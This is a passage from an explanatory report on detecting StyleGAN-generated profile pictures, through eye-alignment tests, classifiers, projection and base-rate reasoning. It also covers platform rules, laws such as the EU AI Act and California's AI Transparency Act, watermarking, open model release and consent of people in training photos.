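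Some programs look for subtler physical errors, such as irregular pupils or reflections that differ between the two eyes. Guo and colleagues saw no abnormal pupils in their StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 pictures, so pupil shape is probably of little use to a person without software.

### The position of the eyes

The eye-position test measures only where the face lies in the frame, regardless of how realistic the picture is. Investigators can do it visually by making several profile pictures transparent and laying them on top of each other. If the faces came from StyleGAN, the eyes line up even though the hair, shoulders and backgrounds do not, whereas ordinary photographs produce a blur.

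Yang and colleagues' Twitter filter selected profile pictures by eye position, using 10,000 faces from Generated Photos as a reference for where a GAN puts the eyes. The selected pictures still needed inspecting, because both researchers rated fewer than one in ten as at least likely to be generated. Most of the rest were presumably photographs that happened to be framed the same way.

Ricker and colleagues used a stricter version to help them label pictures by hand. Software finds the eyes, ears, nose and mouth and records 12 coordinates, $L_1$ to $L_{12}$. Each coordinate has a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in a reference set of generated faces. A picture counts as aligned if

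$$|L_i - \mu_i| < k\sigma_i \quad \text{for all twelve } i$$

They set $k = 7$, the smallest whole number at which every generated face in their validation set passed.

Cropping the picture defeats both versions of the test because it moves the eyes relative to the frame. Rotating or stretching it also defeats them. Matching alignment does little on its own to prove that a face is generated, since the real portraits in FFHQ have exactly the same alignment.

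Eye position remained a clue after several more conspicuous ones were fixed. StyleGAN2 removed the water droplets and the teeth that stayed facing the camera, and StyleGAN3 addressed the texture sticking in animations. Those were faults in the network, whereas the eye position comes from the way Nvidia's software cropped the training portraits. The discriminator penalizes faces whose eyes are elsewhere, so a better generator reproduces the position more faithfully. The company Generated Photos trained its models on its own photographs, yet Yang and colleagues found that its faces also had their features in the same places. The clue disappears only when someone alters the picture or uses a generator trained on differently framed images.

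### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and estimates the probability that the picture is generated. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled photographs and generated images. It can learn from traces that people do not see, such as regularities in the fine pixel pattern, so it doesn't depend on visible errors such as mismatched earrings.

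In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang and colleagues showed that a classifier trained on a single generator could recognise images from other generators. Karras and colleagues cited this work in the StyleGAN2 paper and agreed that classifiers were quite reliable regardless of an image's origin, but doubted that this would last.

Guo and colleagues describe detectors that are very accurate under controlled conditions but often become less accurate on unfamiliar generators, updated models, and compressed or edited images. Compression matters especially for profile pictures because platforms shrink and re-encode uploads, which can erase the fine traces that detectors rely on. Ricker and colleagues first tried ready-made detectors on Twitter pictures and found that they had to train their own.

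Besides passing their training images through Twitter, the researchers added 10,000 pictures from the accounts with the most followers, because FFHQ portraits are a poor sample of what real users upload. They assumed that such popular users rarely have fake portraits. They also discarded pictures with no face or only a small one before they reached the classifier, which might otherwise have labeled a logo as a generated face. The combined training set gave the best results even when users had zoomed in on a picture during upload, which the eye-position test can't handle.

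General-purpose AI models are a newer option for detecting generated faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models that accept both images and text are better at this task than young adults. The humans are still better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a better guide to whether they are right. The models' poorer calibration is a practical weakness because moderators need to know which verdicts to check.

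### Tracing a face to its generator

Projection answers a narrower question: could this particular generator have made this picture? The investigator needs the picture and a working copy of the generator. A program starts from some code $w$, generates a face, measures how far it differs from the suspect picture, and adjusts $w$ to reduce the difference. It repeats this until the match stops improving. Karras and colleagues score the result with LPIPS, a measure based on a neural network that approximates how different two images look to people:

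$$D = \mathrm{LPIPS}\left[x,\; g(\tilde{g}^{-1}(x))\right]$$

Here $x$ is the suspect picture, $\tilde{g}^{-1}(x)$ is the best code the search found, and $g$ turns this code back into an image. A very small $D$ means the generator can reproduce the picture.

A match counts as evidence only if the search is restricted. Earlier methods used a separate $w$ for every layer, which gives closer matches but can reproduce pictures that the generator would never make, including real photographs. Karras and colleagues therefore allowed only one $w$ for the whole network. They also let the program adjust the per-pixel noise, but penalised any noise that began to form a coherent pattern, because it could have carried part of the picture.

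With the original StyleGAN, the program often found a fairly close face but the wrong background, even for pictures StyleGAN had made, which should have had a matching code. StyleGAN2's smoother mapping from code to image made the search much more successful. The search recreated generated faces almost perfectly, but its versions of real training photographs differed clearly from the originals, so Karras and colleagues could attribute StyleGAN2 images to their generator almost unambiguously.

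Projection is the most specific of the four methods, and a close match is strong evidence that the generator made the face. A poor match is much weaker evidence of a photograph, because another generator may have made the face, or someone may have cropped it. Ricker and colleagues found that cropping distorts the reconstruction, so they used projection only on aligned pictures. Projection also requires access to the generator's internal workings, and companies that sell faces or run closed image models have no need to provide it.

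### Why a good detector is often wrong

Even an accurate detector runs into trouble on a large platform, because nearly all the pictures it examines are real. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 520 of 1,000,000 profile pictures are generated, which is the rate Ricker and colleagues found on Twitter. A detector catches 99 percent of the generated faces and wrongly flags 1 percent of the real ones. It finds about 515 of the 520 fakes. It also flags about 9,995 of the 999,480 real pictures. The share of flags that are right is

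$$\frac{515}{515 + 9{,}995} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5 percent. A platform that suspended every flagged account would remove about 19 users with real pictures for each one with a generated face.

For half its flags to be right, the detector would need a far lower rate of false alarms, about one in 1,900 real pictures. Specialised systems can do much better than that. Ricker and colleagues estimated an error rate for their classifier that works out at about 108 false alarms in the whole Twitter sample, or one in roughly 139,000 pictures. Their classifier only had to detect a single well-understood type of face, and covering every current generator would be harder. People wrongly flag real faces far more often. The experiments on people typically used equal numbers of real and generated faces, so 70 percent accuracy in a test is a poor guide to how often a suspicious Twitter user would be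 right.

Checking account behaviour first can raise the share of generated faces among the pictures to be examined. Yang and colleagues looked for accounts that followed one another, had similar profiles and repeated the same activity, and for names that did not seem to match the face. Suppose such signals lead investigators to 1,000 accounts, 300 of which have generated faces. The same imperfect detector would flag 297 of those 300 correctly and 7 of the others falsely, so about 98 percent of its flags would be right.

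Platforms have good reason to examine both the profile picture and the account's behaviour, as Meta's investigators did. Investigators can't tell from the picture alone what an account is for, since someone might use a generated face to stay private. Checking behaviour can also expose fake accounts that use stolen photographs, which a test for generated faces would miss.

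## Platform rules and laws on generated faces

Facebook removed The BL's network in 2019 for coordinated inauthentic behavior. The generated portraits were at most evidence of the deception, and the accounts would have broken the same rule with stolen photographs. Platforms still rely mainly on rules about what an account does and who it claims to be. Lawmakers have concentrated on research and on labels for generated images.

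### Rules on accounts

Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* policy forbids using a network of accounts, pages or groups to deceive others about who is behind it. Meta reserves the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for sophisticated cases, in which false identities are central and the operators work to avoid detection or appear authentic. The content of the posts makes no difference. Meta removes the assets involved but may leave up a community whose real members had no part in the deception.

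Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* policy covers single fake profiles, as opposed to networks, and bans misleading people about one's identity. Meta looks at signs such as repeated changes of name or age, a misleading biography and stock imagery. The list does not mention generated faces, but it only gives examples, so a reviewer could presumably count a generated face as a sign. Facebook also requires the name a person uses in everyday life and may restrict an account that represents a fictional character. A profile of an invented person would therefore break Facebook's rules whatever picture it used. The everyday-name rule does not apply to Instagram or Threads, where the case would depend more on whether the profile misleads people.

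Under its 2023 *Misleading and deceptive identities policy*, X (formerly Twitter) considered an account deceptive if it used a computer-generated image of a person to pose as someone who doesn't exist. X could suspend the account and ask for government identification before restoring it. Users could still use pseudonyms and didn't have to show their own faces.

X later merged this policy with its rules on spam and manipulated media. X said in its *California Terms of Service Report* that the merger changed no policy language, but the current text, *Authenticity* (2025), puts more weight on motive. It lists AI-generated profile photos, along with stock and stolen ones, as possible parts of a fake persona when the purpose is to deceive. This wording probably allows people to use a generated face only for privacy, which was less clear under the 2023 wording.

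LinkedIn's rule is the strictest of the three because it applies regardless of the user's motive. Its *Professional Community Policies* prohibit a profile photo of someone else or any other image that is "not your likeness". A StyleGAN portrait of a nonexistent person clearly breaks this rule, although an AI-made headshot that resembles the member might not. The user agreement, included in LinkedIn's *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), also allows each member only one account, in their real name.

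According to MPR News (2022), LinkedIn investigated the sales personas that Goldstein and DiResta reported and removed the profiles that broke its policies, but gave no details of how it had investigated. Goldstein and DiResta thought LinkedIn's rules already appeared to ban generated profile pictures, but recommended an explicit policy so that outside sales firms could not claim ignorance. They doubted that a total ban was right, because an artist who works with AI might have a good reason to use a generated portrait.

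They also suggested that platforms scan pictures at upload, have staff check the flagged accounts, and notify a company when a new profile names it as an employer. LinkedIn has since introduced a model that scans new profile photos for signs of AI generation, Computer Weekly reported. Notifying employers could expose an invented employee whose picture was a stolen photograph or a generated face that the scanner missed.

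### Rules on manipulated media

In January 2020, weeks after it removed The BL's network, Facebook announced a ban on some deepfakes. Axios' *Facebook changing deepfake policies* (2020) noted that critics had attacked the company for leaving up a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020) give two conditions, both of which a video had to meet:

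- It would probably mislead an average person into thinking that someone in it had said words they never said.
- Artificial intelligence had merged, replaced or superimposed content onto the video to make it look authentic.

A still portrait of a nonexistent person meets neither condition, because it isn't a video and contains no speech to falsify. Facebook knew about such portraits. In its announcement, the company also mentioned the network it had removed the month before, according to Security Magazine.

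Twitter announced a broader policy on 4 February 2020 (Wagner, 2020, *Twitter will label, remove ‘deepfake’ videos under new policy*). It took effect on 5 March and covered images as well as video and audio. Twitter considered whether the media was significantly and deceptively altered or fabricated, whether it was shared deceptively, and whether it was likely to cause serious harm, such as violence or voter suppression. Twitter would remove media that met all three tests and could label media that met only some.

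A generated portrait could pass the first test, although one of Twitter's listed factors was whether the media showed "a real person". It could also pass the second, because Twitter considered the information on the profile of the account that shared it. But an ordinary headshot is unlikely to cause serious harm by itself, and Twitter wrote the labelling rules for media in tweets. The policy could have applied to a generated face that someone posted as a photograph of a witness, but it was poorly suited to the same face used as a profile picture.

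The platforms' current media rules have much the same gap. Meta's *Misinformation* policy requires users to disclose digitally created or altered video and audio if it is photorealistic or sounds realistic. Meta may label a still image, but only if it creates a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. X considers whether misleading media could cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or cause serious harm. In late 2024, LinkedIn added a disclosure rule for synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. An ordinary generated portrait rarely fits any of these descriptions, so its removal usually depends on the account rules.

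### The American research law

The U.S. Congress passed the *Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act* in December 2020. The act directs the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, to support work on manipulated and synthetic content. This work may cover forensic tools, watermarks, how people respond to such content and how to teach the public to recognise it. The act imposes no duties on platforms or on people who make fake profiles.

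Congress gave a narrower task to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had to support research into the measurements and standards needed to examine what GANs produce, and consult companies and researchers about voluntary standards. Congress also ordered the heads of both agencies to report within a year on whether they could work with private companies on detection. The law sets aside no money for these tasks. It also covers other technologies that synthesise or manipulate content, because Congress expected GANs to have successors.

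It is hard to say what the law achieved. *Deep Fakes and National Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) described the law's instructions more than two years later but reported no results, and it is unclear whether the agencies delivered their joint report. NIST has worked on detecting generated images. NIST (2025) listed detecting GAN images as a task in its Open Media Forensics Challenge, and Awad and Iyer describe a 2025 pilot study of how well software detects AI-generated images. Neither project is clear evidence of the law's effect, because NIST also had other reasons to do this work. For example, NIST's *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* links the agency's work on *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) to a presidential executive order.

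The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, ran separate detection programmes. One of them, Semantic Forensics, looks for inconsistencies such as mismatched earrings and ranks suspicious images for human review. According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA requested $18 million for Semantic Forensics for fiscal year 2024, $4 million less than the programme received for 2023.

### Duties to mark and disclose

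Newer laws in Europe, China and California apply to the image itself. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the provider of a generator from the deployer who uses it. The provider must mark synthetic images so that software can detect that they are artificial. This duty applies regardless of whom an image shows, so it covers faces of people who do not exist.

The EU AI Act requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. It defines a deepfake as content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. An ordinary StyleGAN portrait resembles an existing person only by accident, so as the Act is worded, its user probably has no duty to disclose it. A false job title on the profile doesn't change this, because the definition concerns only the image. A real background could bring a portrait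 under the definition, as when the Unheard Voice operators placed a generated face in front of a building at the University of Baghdad. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, but this exclusion wouldn't cover a sales firm.

China's 2025 labelling measures cover faces of invented people, because they build on earlier rules that explicitly mention face generation. A service that generates faces must add a visible label and place a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about suspected synthetic content if they detect other traces of it. Users must declare generated content when they post it. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then explain the user's obligations and keep a record for at least six months.

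California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in each image, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for checking whether an image came from their system. A 2025 amendment delayed these duties and will also require large platforms to show users the origin information that a file carries.

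| Duty | Who must comply | Covers a portrait of nobody? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable mark | Providers of generators | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
| EU: deepfake disclosure | Professional users | Probably not | 2 August 2026 |
| China: visible and hidden labels | Services, platforms and users | Yes | 1 September 2025 |
| California: hidden disclosure | Large providers | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
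| California: display of origin data | Large platforms | Yes, if the file carries the data | 1 January 2027 |

The first date may not apply to generators already on the market, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give their providers extra time. Whether the marking duty bound those providers in December 2026 depends on the transition period that lawmakers adopted.

### Whether marks can work

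The main objection to marking is that deceivers, the people the rules most need to reach, will avoid it. A screenshot discards a picture's metadata, and cropping or compression may damage a watermark in the pixels. Deceivers can also choose a generator that adds no mark. The StyleGAN models that people have downloaded since 2019 add none, and a new law cannot change the copies on private computers.

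Supporters of marking reply that it doesn't have to stop everyone, since many operators are careless. Those behind the spam network that Ricker and colleagues found, for example, reused pictures across accounts and might not have bothered to remove a mark. Marking may also become more useful as operators move from StyleGAN to commercial tools. The romance scammer made a receptionist's portrait with ChatGPT, and OpenAI can mark every image that ChatGPT produces.

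The Congressional Research Service notes that developers could quickly update generators to defeat each new detector, so some analysts also want platforms to label or authenticate content. Others answer that such requirements could burden platforms or restrict free speech and artistic expression, and that existing law is enough. Marking generated images is probably worthwhile because most people won't bother to remove the marks, provided that nobody treats a missing mark as proof that a photograph is real.

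Even an intact mark achieves little if the platform ignores it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was concerned by reports that Meta applies the standard inconsistently. It also urged Meta to do more about deceptive AI content from inauthentic networks. The case concerned a misleading post, but the same inconsistency would affect a marked profile picture.

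### Open release

When Karras and colleagues at Nvidia published StyleGAN3, they named fake portraits on social media as a possible harm and proposed two remedies: watermarks built into models and large-scale authenticity checks by the major platforms. They released the code and trained models with the paper.

One watermarking method hides a fingerprint in the training pictures. The generator learns to reproduce the fingerprint along with the faces, so each output carries it without a separate marking step. This is harder to avoid than a label added afterwards, which anyone with the code could switch off. But someone who has the model can still remove the fingerprint by training the model further on unmarked pictures.

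Open release has helped people who detect fakes. Projection, the search for the latent code that produces a suspect face, requires a working copy of the generator, and researchers need large numbers of generated faces to train classifiers. Nvidia wrote in its notes to the StyleGAN3 code that, before the release, it had given images to researchers in DARPA's Semantic Forensics programme so they could test their detectors. GANs also have uses unrelated to deception. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of synthetic medical images, which can help train software to recognise rare diseases while exposing less patient data.

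The case against releasing a model is that the release cannot be undone. The Congressional Research Service notes that freely available software lets even unskilled people make convincing fakes. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can mark the pictures, limit how many each customer makes and close an abuser's account, but it gives up these controls when it publishes the model.

ThisPersonDoesNotExist was a hosted service, so its owner, Phillip Wang, could have marked or limited its output, yet it became one of the easiest sources of faces for fake profiles. But Wang could build the site because Nvidia had released StyleGAN. Giving detection researchers early access to a new face generator and delaying its public release would keep some of the benefits of release at a lower risk. Nvidia can no longer do this with StyleGAN because it is already public.

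### The people in the training photographs

The people pictured in FFHQ had little say in how their portraits were used, because the permissive licences on the Flickr photos came from whoever uploaded them, usually the photographer. These licences let others copy the photographs, but they do not show that the people in them agreed to help train a face generator. Some of those people were children.

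Nvidia lets people search FFHQ by Flickr username and ask for a photo's removal. This helps photographers more than the people pictured, who may not know who took the photo or where it ended up. Removing a photo from the dataset also has no effect on generators already trained on it.

Patrick Tinsley, Adam Czajka and Patrick Flynn tested whether those generators can reveal the identities of people in their training data. In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021), they used five face-matching methods to compare StyleGAN2's output with its training portraits. Without attacking or altering the generator, they found signs that identity information had passed from the real faces into the generated ones, but only with some of the methods. This is weak evidence that a particular sitter could be recognised, though it does mean that a StyleGAN2 face may draw more on one real person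 than the phrase "does not exist" suggests.
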